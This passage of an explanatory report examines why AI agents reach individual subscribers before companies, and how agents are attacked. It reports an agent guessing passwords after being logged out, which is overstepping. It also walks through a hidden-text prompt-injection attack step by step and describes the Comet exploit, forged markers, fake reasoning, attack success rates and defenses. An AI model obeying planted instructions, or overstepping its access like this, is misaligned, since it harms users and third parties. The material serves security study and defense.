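| A public statement that SOC 2 or ISO audits cover it | None found by 14 September | – |

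The date for health data is approximate because it relies on two sources. In mid-September, Harmonic reported that Anthropic's business associate agreement still excluded Cowork. By late November, Anthropic had extended the agreement to Cowork sessions that run on an employee's own computer, if the customer applied a special configuration. That configuration disables cloud sessions, so at a hospital that uses it, Cowork can't keep working in the cloud after an employee closes their laptop.

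Some records were still incomplete. The audit log that administrators can download is separate from the compliance API, and Harmonic found no Cowork events in it. In late November, companies could retrieve transcripts of local sessions but still couldn't delete them centrally. Harmonic advised companies to turn on the compliance API before they started using Cowork, because the API's activity feed doesn't include events from before it was turned on.

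The wait for Cowork depended heavily on the kind of company. A design studio with no special duties could use it within a month of the consumer launch. A broker that needed full transcripts for its archive waited about six or seven months, and a hospital that wanted to use patient data waited at least eight.

### Defaults that change

An administrator's decision about an agent may not last, because suppliers change defaults after launch. OpenAI turned on ChatGPT Work for Enterprise customers on 23 July 2026, when its two-week preview ended, except where administrators had opted out. It had done the same with less risky features, after a four-week preview for shared projects in 2025 and a preview of about two weeks for improved memory in June 2026.

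Two weeks is long enough to read the documentation, choose settings or opt out, but short for a full review of a new agent. A company that needs more time has to turn the agent off before the preview ends. If its administrators are on holiday or miss the notice, employees get an agent that nobody at the company has approved.

It is harder to tell when the default changed for Claude in Chrome. Shortly before the general release on 26 August 2026, Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* described the extension as off by default for Enterprise. The launch post, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, explained how administrators could manage the extension but didn't mention a default. By 1 November, Anthropic's setup guide described it as on by default for Enterprise unless the organization had already disabled it or had enabled HIPAA settings.

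Harmonic dates the change to 10 September, 15 days after the general release. It gives the same date for the browser built into Cowork, but The Next Web's *Claude now has its own browser* (2026) reported on 27 August that this browser was already on by default for Enterprise. Anthropic may have announced the new default before applying it to Enterprise customers. Anthropic's guidance is still inconsistent. On its Cowork page in late November, it told Enterprise owners that they needed to enable Claude in Chrome before employees could use the side panel. Most likely, the extension was off until the general release and came on in September.

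The exception for organizations that had "already disabled" the extension may not have protected everyone who wanted it off, because an administrator who was happy with the old default had no reason to touch the switch. Harmonic told security teams to check the current setting and not assume the extension was still off. Even where the default changed, the extension isn't in a browser until an employee installs it or the company deploys it.

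### Whose delay is it?

Supplier delay lasts until the developer provides everything a particular company needs. Customer delay is the time the company then takes to review the agent, configure it and turn it on. Release notes give dates for the supplier's part but not for when each customer turned the agent on, so they can't show how long approval usually takes.

Harmonic's guide, based on conversations with security teams that were deploying Cowork, described "We're Not Enabling Cowork Yet" as a common position in September 2026, at least seven months after organizations first got access. Harmonic gave no numbers, and it sells products to companies with these worries. Some of the teams it included among those holding back were waiting for a health-data agreement from Anthropic rather than delaying out of caution.

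Companies are delayed partly by the number of people who have to act. At a company using Claude, only the Primary Owner can turn on the compliance API. Before Claude can send email or edit files through Microsoft 365, a Microsoft administrator has to approve the new permissions and a Claude administrator has to enable them. For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic recommends that a company run a pilot, allowing a few trusted sites, limiting who can install the extension and expanding access as it gathers feedback. A company can do some of this work, such as setting up roles and logging, while the agent is still off.

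A broker might have waited half a year for Anthropic and then spent more time on its own review of Cowork. Even if a bank that required audit logs had reviewed Atlas in a day, it would have had no version it could use before OpenAI withdrew the browser.

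## Why do developers start with individual subscribers?

A broker or a hospital has to wait for an agent because of compliance work, but that doesn't explain why anyone else gets the agent in the meantime. Anthropic could have finished Cowork's access controls and session records first, then released it to every plan on the same day.

There are at least six possible explanations, and several may be true at once. In the table, "stated" means a developer has publicly given this reason for limiting an early release. "Inferred" means outsiders have to work out the reason from the timing or terms of releases.

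| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance work delays the enterprise version | Organizations get the agent once its controls are ready | Inferred |
| Real use exposes faults that laboratory tests miss | A small group goes first, and access widens as defenses improve | Stated |
| Developers compete for users' habits | Launches follow rivals' launches, with free or generous early use | Inferred |
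| High prices ration scarce computing | Expensive plans go first, and cheaper ones follow as costs fall | Stated |
| Developers may train on consumers' data | Plans that exclude training by default have to wait | Inferred |
| Consumer terms make changes and withdrawals easy | Companies get only settled products | Inferred |

The timing of some releases partly fits the compliance explanation. Anthropic removed Cowork's "research preview" label on the same day it added six features for companies, including role-based access and spending limits for groups, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic scales up with enterprise features for Claude Cowork and Managed Agents*. But organizations had already been using Cowork for about two months.

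ChatGPT agent had incomplete controls too. Enterprise owners could turn it on or off, set access by role and control which apps it connected to. Its compliance logs included the agent's conversations but not its individual actions. If OpenAI held the agent back for 22 days to prepare it for companies, it was waiting only for basic controls.

### Subscribers as testers

Anthropic explained its reasons most fully in August 2025, when it began testing its browser agent with 1,000 Max subscribers. Its employees had already used early versions to manage calendars and file routine expense reports, but the company wrote in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that "internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse". It wanted to see what people asked for, which sites they visited and how hostile content appeared in practice, and planned to use the results to improve its filters and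 underlying models.

Anthropic asked for trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browsers and "who don't have setups that are safety-critical or otherwise sensitive". It advised them to start with sites they trusted and to avoid financial, legal and medical ones. In Anthropic's tests, about one in nine attacks on the agent succeeded even with the new defenses.

That is a good reason not to start with a large company. An employee's browser often gives access to customer records or payroll, so few companies could truthfully say they meet Anthropic's condition. A volunteer at home can use a browser that is signed in to few accounts.

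The selection of testers was weak, though. Anthropic recruited them through a waitlist for Max subscribers, who paid $100 or $200 a month, according to VentureBeat. People who pay that much for AI probably use it for work, and a consultant with clients' contracts in her inbox could easily decide that her setup wasn't sensitive. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any check on what testers had in their accounts. By late November, the extension was open to every Max subscriber.

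The pilot was also a limited test of security. Testers who followed the advice kept the agent away from banks and hospitals, where a successful attack could do the most damage. Criminals have little reason to design attacks for 1,000 people. A developer can learn a lot from a pilot of that size about ordinary requests and needless warnings, but probably much less about real attackers.

OpenAI makes a more general argument for releasing systems early, a practice it calls iterative deployment. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, to arrive in a sudden jump. If so, it made sense to treat each system with great caution, and OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It argues that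 "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

This argument supports releasing agents early, but it doesn't establish who should get them first. OpenAI could learn from a law firm's use of an agent as well as from a subscriber's. The argument is most convincing when early failures are small and easy to undo. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude followed instructions in a malicious email and deleted the user's messages without asking. If that happened to a subscriber, they would lose their messages, even though the developer would learn something useful from the failure.

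Individuals can join a test by clicking a button, while a company may need weeks to review it. Developers do also use companies as early testers. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the payments company Stripe used it to make a change across 50 million lines of code, according to Anthropic.

OpenAI has also given testing as a reason for limiting particular products. In September 2025 it offered Pulse, which researches in the background and prepares a daily briefing, only to Pro subscribers. It planned to "learn and improve from early use" before moving to Plus, as Parisi (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Agentic ChatGPT Pulse Aims to Help Start Each Day*. A year later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that starting dots with Pro would help the company and its users learn how people use them. In November OpenAI tried dots with selected Plus subscribers, according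 to Keverenge, before opening them to everyone on the plan. This gradual expansion fits the testing explanation. But OpenAI had also offered Enterprise customers a beta from the first day, so it was willing to learn from companies too.

### Scarce computing

Altman's other reason for starting with Pro was that dots need a lot of computing power. He had given the same reason in September 2025 for limiting some features, which he didn't name, to Pro at first. Because of their cost, he wrote, they would "initially only be available to Pro subscribers", as quoted in BGR's *Sam Altman Teases Mysterious But Expensive ChatGPT Features Coming Soon*. When OpenAI extended dots to Plus, it said more efficient models had made this possible.

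A high price limits the number of users but doesn't guarantee that they are profitable. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 Pro plan because people used it much more than expected (Fortune, 2025). A developer that limits sign-ups with a high price may therefore end up with a small group of very heavy users. They could be useful testers because they will run into more of an agent's faults, but they also use the most computing per person.

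OpenAI's offers around the launch of dots don't suggest a severe shortage. OpenAI says that using a dot didn't count toward a subscriber's allowance for the first month. When that month ended, it doubled the ChatGPT Work and Codex usage included in its $100 and $500 plans.

Scarce computing can explain why Pro subscribers get agents before Plus subscribers, but it explains less well why individuals get them before companies. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it allowed Pro subscribers 400 messages a month and Plus and Team users 40, according to The Decoder. Enterprise users also got 40 under standard pricing. An Enterprise user would therefore have needed roughly as much computing as a Plus subscriber, yet OpenAI gave Plus subscribers access first.

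If computing capacity were the main constraint, we would expect developers to favor customers who pay more, whether individuals or organizations. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT Work comes close to this pattern, since it went to Pro and Enterprise subscribers before Plus and Business subscribers.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 is an even clearer example. The company expected very high demand, so it based access on how customers paid. Those who paid by usage, including organizations on some Enterprise plans, got full access. Flat-rate plans, from Pro to per-seat Enterprise plans, were to include the model for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to buy credits to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity. (Anthropic suspended the model for other reasons before the two weeks were up.)

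### Competition

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it releases agents to individuals first in order to beat a rival, though reporters often describe the launches that way. Forlini presented dots as a rival to Meta's Muse. CIO Dive placed Anthropic's phone and computer-control features in a string of launches that followed the release of OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose popularity had surged.

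Anthropic came closest to acknowledging competitive pressure in its Chrome announcement. It wrote that other companies' browser agents were already appearing, which made its own work "especially urgent". It gave safety as the reason, saying it wanted to solve the security problems and share the solutions. But competitors' agents would also give a company worried about losing users a reason to hurry. Forrester's *Anthropic Doubles Down On Agentic For The Enterprise* was more critical of the company as a whole, judging that it had relaxed some of its more cautious safeguards to stay competitive.

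Competition explains why developers release agents quickly better than it explains why they start with individual subscribers. VentureBeat described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing for enterprise customers, with the ability to ship working agents becoming decisive, so it would seem natural to start with companies. Developers may expect people to get used to an agent at home and then ask for it at work, but that is an inference about their plans.

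Free trials also fit the idea that developers compete to shape users' habits, because somebody who relies on an agent for a month is more likely to pay for it afterward. But OpenAI gave the free month of dots to Pro, Business and Enterprise users. It also offered two free weeks of workspace agents, which were available only to organizations. OpenAI seems to compete for the habits of both individuals and organizations.

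### Training data and contracts

An agent's records could be valuable for training because they can include screenshots of each web page, what the agent did next, and any correction the user made. OpenAI doesn't train its models on business customers' data by default, including data from ChatGPT agent sessions. It may train on the data of Plus and Pro subscribers, depending on their settings.

OpenAI's explanation of those settings was confusing. In one part of its help page for ChatGPT agent, it told Plus and Pro subscribers that it used their data to improve its models if they had opted in. Elsewhere on the page, it said its staff might look at their content for this purpose unless they had opted out, and explained how to turn training off. Subscribers who had never opened the settings couldn't tell from these statements whether OpenAI might use their data to improve its models.

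OpenAI probably did not start with individuals mainly to collect training data, because it would then have had little reason to include small-team plans. Team customers got ChatGPT agent on the first day, and Business Premium customers got dots. A training-data motive fits Anthropic's record better, because Anthropic usually makes Team customers wait along with Enterprise customers and openly planned to use its Chrome pilot to train its models.

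When Anthropic released Fable 5, however, it began requiring all customers, including businesses, to let it keep their traffic with its most capable models for 30 days. It promised to use these records only for safety, not for training. A developer that needs evidence of attacks can therefore change its business terms instead of relying on consumers. Training data is probably a benefit of releasing to individuals first, but there is little evidence that it determines the order.

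Contract terms may be another reason developers start with individuals. Individuals usually subscribe month to month on standard terms that let the supplier change or withdraw a feature. A large company may negotiate for more. Forrester advises buyers to make sure their contracts cover responsibility for an agent's actions, supplier support and a way to leave without losing the workflows they have built. A supplier would find it hard to promise all this for a product it expects to redesign within months.

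In practice, companies have had little protection from sudden changes. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT agent and Atlas after Enterprise customers had got access to them. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for both companies and individuals on 12 June 2026, three days after launching it. Suppliers can also label a product a beta or a research preview, as OpenAI did when it offered dots to Enterprise customers. This lets them keep much of the freedom to change products that they have with individual subscribers.

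### Agents that need a company

Agents built for teams are an exception, because organizations got them before individual subscribers did. In OpenAI's examples, as Neowin described them, one workspace agent monitors Slack, support channels and public forums, then turns customers' comments into prioritized tickets. Another researches potential customers, drafts follow-up emails and updates the sales database. Someone with authority over those systems has to connect the agents to them, and an individual subscriber usually doesn't have a sales database to connect.

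OpenAI supplied administrator controls and monitoring on the day it launched these agents, so a developer can build controls before launch when it can't sell the product without them. A developer can sell a one-person agent to individuals, who don't need single sign-on or compliance logs. It can earn money and learn from them while it finishes those features.

This combination explains more launches than any of the six reasons alone. The product is ready for individuals first because selling to companies takes more compliance work. The developer has reasons not to wait until it is ready for companies too, since it wants to test the product and faces pressure from competitors. Computing costs then affect which individuals get it.

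### Models that can hack

AI developers reversed the usual order for models that are very good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusually strong hacking skills. It had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, security flaws unknown to the software's makers. A draft post that leaked before the announcement warned of coming models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

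Anthropic kept the model off its consumer plans and instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, was to give defenders a "head start". Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants to search for flaws and fix them. It later extended the program to about 150 more organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

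Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public on 9 June, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The same underlying model came in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with separate AI systems checking each request. If they detected a request about hacking, an older, less capable model answered it instead. Claude Mythos 5, without the hacking restrictions, went only to organizations that already had the preview.

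Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets around the safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic still suspended both models on 12 June and began restoring them on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back for a set of US organizations after the US government approved it and lifted export controls, so the order of its release wasn't entirely Anthropic's choice.

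OpenAI followed a similar path with GPT-6 Astra, but much faster. In early August it announced a delay because of the model's hacking ability. Days later it offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The company wanted to equip trusted defenders before attackers could use such tools at scale, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*.

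On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released it to a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders. Customers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans were due to get it within days, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

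Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that this first stage was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. A few days is enough to run a scan and fix the most urgent problems, but a large company can take much longer to repair and update all its software. OpenAI provided longer-lasting protection by separately limiting access to Astra's most advanced hacking functions. It gave them to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to approved defenders.

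For ordinary work, OpenAI soon returned to the usual pattern of starting with individual subscribers. About a week after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described Astra as available in ChatGPT Work and Codex, but off by default for Enterprise.

### Who would be harmed?

Both patterns may arise because developers give defenders access first when they fear harm to third parties, and individuals first when the harm would fall mainly on the user. When a browser agent goes wrong, the main victim is often its user, who chose to take the risk, whereas a hospital and its patients never agreed to the risk that a criminal would use a model to break in. This is an inference from developers' choices, since none has stated it as a rule.

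Anthropic seems to have chosen the first users of both its Chrome pilot and Mythos to reduce potential damage. For the Chrome pilot, it sought individuals who had little to lose, and for Mythos, it sought organizations whose software other people depend on.

Developers may also start with individual subscribers to protect themselves. Harm to third parties gets governments involved. Mythos had attracted regulatory scrutiny, and the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on the model on the day Astra was released, according to Semafor. A subscriber who loses an email archive is unlikely to cause the developer that much trouble. Protecting the public would lead to the same order of release, so the order can't show how much each motive matters.

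Consumer agents also don't fit the simple version of the rule, because they can harm third parties. A subscriber's inbox contains other people's messages, and an attacker who took over an agent could use it to send fraudulent emails to the subscriber's friends. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that can read and send a user's text messages, although by default it asks before sending. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses. Dots launched on Astra 26 days after the model's restricted release. OpenAI evidently accepts some risk to third parties in its consumer products, as long as it thinks its safeguards prevent severe harm.

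"Defenders first" is also too narrow, because Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version of the model without its biology restrictions to use for research, not defense. It limited access to researchers it trusted not to misuse the model, since the same abilities could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

Most organizations didn't benefit from the reversed order either. A dental practice on Claude Team, or a retailer on an Enterprise plan, had no more access to Mythos in May 2026 than a Pro subscriber did. Anthropic decided access by whether it had vetted a customer instead of by its usual division between consumer and enterprise plans.

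A rule about vetting therefore fits the cases better. When developers fear severe harm to outsiders, they choose their first users carefully, mostly organizations with relevant skills. For other products, they start with whoever needs the least preparation, usually individuals for a personal agent and companies for a shared one. Vetting standards vary widely, however. Anthropic selected organizations for Mythos by the software they were responsible for, but in announcing the Chrome pilot, it left subscribers to judge whether their own setups were sensitive.

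### The iPhone and the BlackBerry

Some workplace technology reached consumers first long before AI agents did. Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007 but didn't support Microsoft Exchange's system for syncing company email, contacts and calendars until July 2008, when it also added remote wipe, which let companies erase lost phones. BlackBerry phones spread through companies first, largely because their best-known email service used a server that the employer's IT staff managed. Personal agents and team agents differ in a similar way, since a product that depends on a company's systems tends to start with companies.

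The comparison also has limits. The first iPhone had no App Store, so its owner couldn't easily install a stranger's software, and the phone didn't act on its own. An agent may have access to its user's email and read strangers' web pages from the first day.

Individuals could buy an iPhone a year before Apple added these business features, but companies got remote wipe first. Apple didn't offer it to ordinary owners until June 2009, about eleven months later, and only with a paid subscription to its MobileMe service.

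## How are agents attacked, and how often does it work?

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a garden center's opening hours and email them to a friend. The agent is signed in to her mailbox. To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker has added a line to the garden center's page, in white text on a white background, that asks for a copy of the latest message from her bank.

1. The agent opens the page and collects its text, including the white line that the user can't see.
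2. The agent's software adds this text to the model's input, after the user's request.
3. The model chooses its next action. If the attack works, it treats the white line as part of the job, finds the bank's message and forwards it to the attacker.
4. The mail service accepts the request because it comes from a signed-in account.
5. The agent emails the opening hours to the friend and reports that it has finished.

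The user sees the job she asked for, done correctly. Many agents keep a history of their actions, but these logs are too long and complex for most people to check, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

### Data and instructions

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. A mail program can display "delete everything" without deleting anything, because it never runs the text of a message as a command. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and all of it can influence what the model does next.

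Developers mark which parts of the model's input came from the user and train the model to give those parts priority. But the model only learns to tend to respect the markers, and attackers can forge them. In a public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, fake markers were among the most effective techniques against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Fake reasoning, written to look like the model's own thoughts, worked best overall.

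An agent can't ignore every instruction in outside content, because users often want it to follow some of them. If a client emails to ask for the latest invoice and the user tells the agent to deal with the email, the agent should send the invoice. It has to judge whether the user would want each instruction carried out, and a clever attacker can make a malicious one look reasonable.

An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. If the agent in the example couldn't send email or contact outside websites, the attacker wouldn't receive the bank's message.

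Attackers can sabotage an agent's work without having a way to send data out. In one contest scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A real user could have missed the deadline, even though no data left the mailbox.

### Comet, Atlas and Claude in Chrome

In July 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found they could take over the agent in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib) describes how they hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user clicked a button to have Comet summarize the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for their Perplexity account and read the code in Gmail, all without further input from the user. It then posted the address and code as a reply to the comment,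 so the attacker could use them to take over the account.

Comet passed the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request. Perplexity released a first fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A second fix seemed to work, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. Later tests showed that Comet was still partly vulnerable.

Brave published another attack on Comet that October, using faint blue text on a yellow background. People could barely see it, but Comet's text recognition could read it in a screenshot, according to PPC Land. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the suppliers had fixed the bugs that Brave reported that month. He said he was "deeply skeptical" of browser agents in general, partly because such attacks were easy to demonstrate.

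Other browsers had similar problems. Since 1995, browsers have used the same-origin policy to stop one website from reading another's data, so a recipe site can't read the bank account open in the next tab. An agent can get around this rule because, like the user, it can see both tabs. In early 2026, University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with agents and found that in four of them, hostile text on one page could make the agent read data from another site (Darinor, *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent*, 2026).

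In June 2026 the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safeguards and leak login details, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. OpenAI withdrew Atlas less than seven weeks later, but the risk remains because its replacements also have to read web pages.

Anthropic's browser agent was one of several that researchers compromised in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that had attacked agents in four different ways within ten days. One of the other methods was to poison an agent's memory, the notes it keeps for later tasks.

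Two months later, researchers showed that malicious browser extensions could manipulate Claude in Chrome, Comet and the agents in several other browsers, according to *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Visiting only trusted sites wouldn't protect somebody who had already installed one.

All of these were demonstrations by researchers. They prove that the attacks are possible, but not that criminals often use them.

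### Attack rates in browsers

When Anthropic began its Chrome pilot in August 2025, about one in nine test attacks succeeded despite the new defenses. In November, Anthropic tested its original and improved safeguards against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With the model Sonnet 4, the attacker succeeded 10.7% of the time against the original safeguards and 2.0% against the improved ones. Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

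The first Max subscribers used the extension with its original safeguards, but Team and Enterprise customers didn't get it until December, after Anthropic had improved those safeguards. On the Sonnet 4 figures, attacks worked about five times as often against the version the early testers had.

Anthropic now publishes browser results in its system cards, the safety reports that developers release with new models. The table combines the November figures with results from the cards for Opus 5 (July 2026) and the later Fable 5.1. In the 2026 tests, the attacker had ten attempts at each scenario. The safeguards were a setting called auto mode, which scans incoming content for hidden instructions and separately checks the agent's actions before they happen.

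| Model | Size of test | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, original safeguards | About 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per rate | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| Sonnet 4, improved safeguards | About 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per rate | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 129 scenarios, 1,290 attempts | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | 129 scenarios, 1,290 attempts | 3.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 110 scenarios, 1,100 attempts | 6.04% | 0.09% |
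| Fable 5.1 | 110 scenarios, 1,100 attempts | 2.64% | 0% |

Anthropic changed the attacks between tests, so only rows from the same test are directly comparable. The fall in success rates is still large. The Decoder ran the optimistic headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but noted that the zero success rate applied only with auto mode on.

Cowork always scans incoming content, but it checks actions only in auto mode, which a user may not have turned on. Anthropic's browser results cover the bare model and full auto mode, but not scanning alone, so they don't show how safe a subscriber is without auto mode.

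The test for Fable 5.1 also used attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, but a real attacker could adapt to the new model and its defenses. Finding no successful attacks in 110 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% of such scenarios.

In coding tests, the security company Gray Swan's first automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 without scanning. A new version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% without scanning and 18.21% with it. Anthropic described the test of the new version as highly permissive because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Even so, the first attacker's low rate was a poor guide to how Opus 5 would do against a better one.

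Anthropic's other safety measures can also make an agent more vulnerable to attack. Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, passes some risky requests to an older model. In the browser test without safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks happened after such a switch. Anthropic said all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

### Other developers and outside tests

VentureBeat noted in its coverage of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic, unlike other developers, reports attack rates separately for browsing, coding and other uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the model behind dots, resisted indirect prompt injections in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for OpenAI's earlier model. Failures therefore fell from about one in 27 queries to about one in 480.

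OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and testing, so the result may overstate how well Astra resists people who attack it in other ways.

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

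The contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The study also wasn't fully independent, because several of its authors worked for companies whose models were in the contest.

Gray Swan has since used attacks from its contests to test newer models. According to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the most resistant rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most other rivals. These results cover coding and other tasks as well as controlling a computer, but they suggest that the choice of model greatly affects a subscriber's risk.

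Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, found that attacks on browser agents succeeded less often than older research had suggested. Earlier papers reported success rates of 42% to 98%, but mostly for models that developers have since retired or for the weakest model in each study. Saban rewrote the papers' attack techniques by hand and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 attacks on multi-step browser tasks succeeded, after Saban excluded a faulty banking task. An automated attacker also failed in all 100 attempts, though it had only five tries at each combination of task and attack.

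The same models did far worse with skill files, written instructions that a coding agent loads to help with a task. Malicious skill files succeeded in up to 40 of 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Models may have learned to resist attacks in web pages better than attacks from other sources. This could affect ordinary subscribers too, because Claude in Chrome can now use their skill files.

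### What happens when an attacker tries again

The success rate per attempt understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

This calculation assumes that the agent reads all 100 attacks, that nobody notices and blocks them, and that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. In practice, attempts aren't independent. Suppose one kind of attack in a test always works and 99 others never do. The average success rate is 1%, but repeating any one of them gives the same result every time.

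We can compare published test results with the results expected under independence. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Anthropic's Opus 5 card.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
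|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The simple formula overstates how much retrying helps attackers, but retrying still helps a lot. Attackers who learn from their failures may do better than those who repeat the same attack, although more attempts also make detection more likely.

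Criminals can also try one attack on many people. If a hostile email has a 0.1% chance of working and reaches 10,000 mailboxes with agents, it will succeed in ten of them on average. The successes could come in clusters, though, because many subscribers use the same model with the same safeguards. An attack could fail almost everywhere until somebody finds a version that works on thousands of accounts.

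### Defenses and their limits

Developers first train the model to resist attacks. Anthropic puts hostile instructions into simulated web pages and rewards the model for refusing to follow them. This training can override careless instructions. In Saban's tests, Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack even after being told to follow any notices on the page. But the skill-file results suggest that training works best against the kinds of attack the model was trained on.

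Classifiers are separate AI systems that scan what the agent reads and flag text that looks like an attack. They helped greatly against Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker, but when Opus 5 controlled a computer directly, the attack success rate was 0.18% with or without them. The few attacks that get past a well-trained model may also look the least suspicious to a classifier.

A check on actions can stop an attack that the first two defenses miss. Anthropic says that in Claude in Chrome's automatic mode, a separate check compares an action with the user's original request before the agent submits a form, sends a message or downloads a file. In the garden center example, the check should flag the attempt to forward a bank's message, because that has nothing to do with opening hours. An attack would be harder to catch if the user had asked the agent to tidy her inbox and an attacker had used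 hidden text to make it archive an important message, because archiving messages is part of that job.

Agents can also ask the user before they act. Claude, for example, still asks before it makes a purchase or shares personal data. Chaikin and Sahib wanted browsers to ask before sending any email, which would stop the attack in the example if the user read the request and refused it. But each request interrupts the user, and people who approve many harmless actions may stop reading the requests carefully.

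The strongest protection is to remove the agent's ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which it built first for organizations, limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker. A stored page could still contain hostile text that misleads the model, but the software blocks live requests whether or not the model recognizes the attack.

Lockdown Mode also removes much of what makes an agent useful. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the version for personal accounts turns off or limits live web access, connected apps, file downloads and Agent Mode. A subscriber can use it while working on something sensitive, but it can't make an agent safe to use for shopping.

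Less drastic limits can leave gaps. According to the vendor blog SuperAlign, researchers at PromptArmor hid instructions in an ordinary-looking file and got Claude in Cowork to send private data out through a connection that its network rules allowed. The attack didn't need the user's explicit approval. Restricting an agent to approved destinations doesn't prevent this if an attacker can collect data at one of them.

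Dziemian and colleagues argued that developers need to train better models and also change how agents are built. One approach is to lock the agent's plan before it reads anything from a stranger. The garden center's page could then supply the opening hours but couldn't add a step that opens the mailbox. Such an agent is safer but less flexible, and many jobs require an agent to change its plan based on what it finds.

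### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents can also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. During Anthropic's internal use of an early version of Opus 5, the agent began guessing passwords after a service accidentally logged it out. On a subscriber's account, the same behavior could lock the owner out or look like an attempted break-in.

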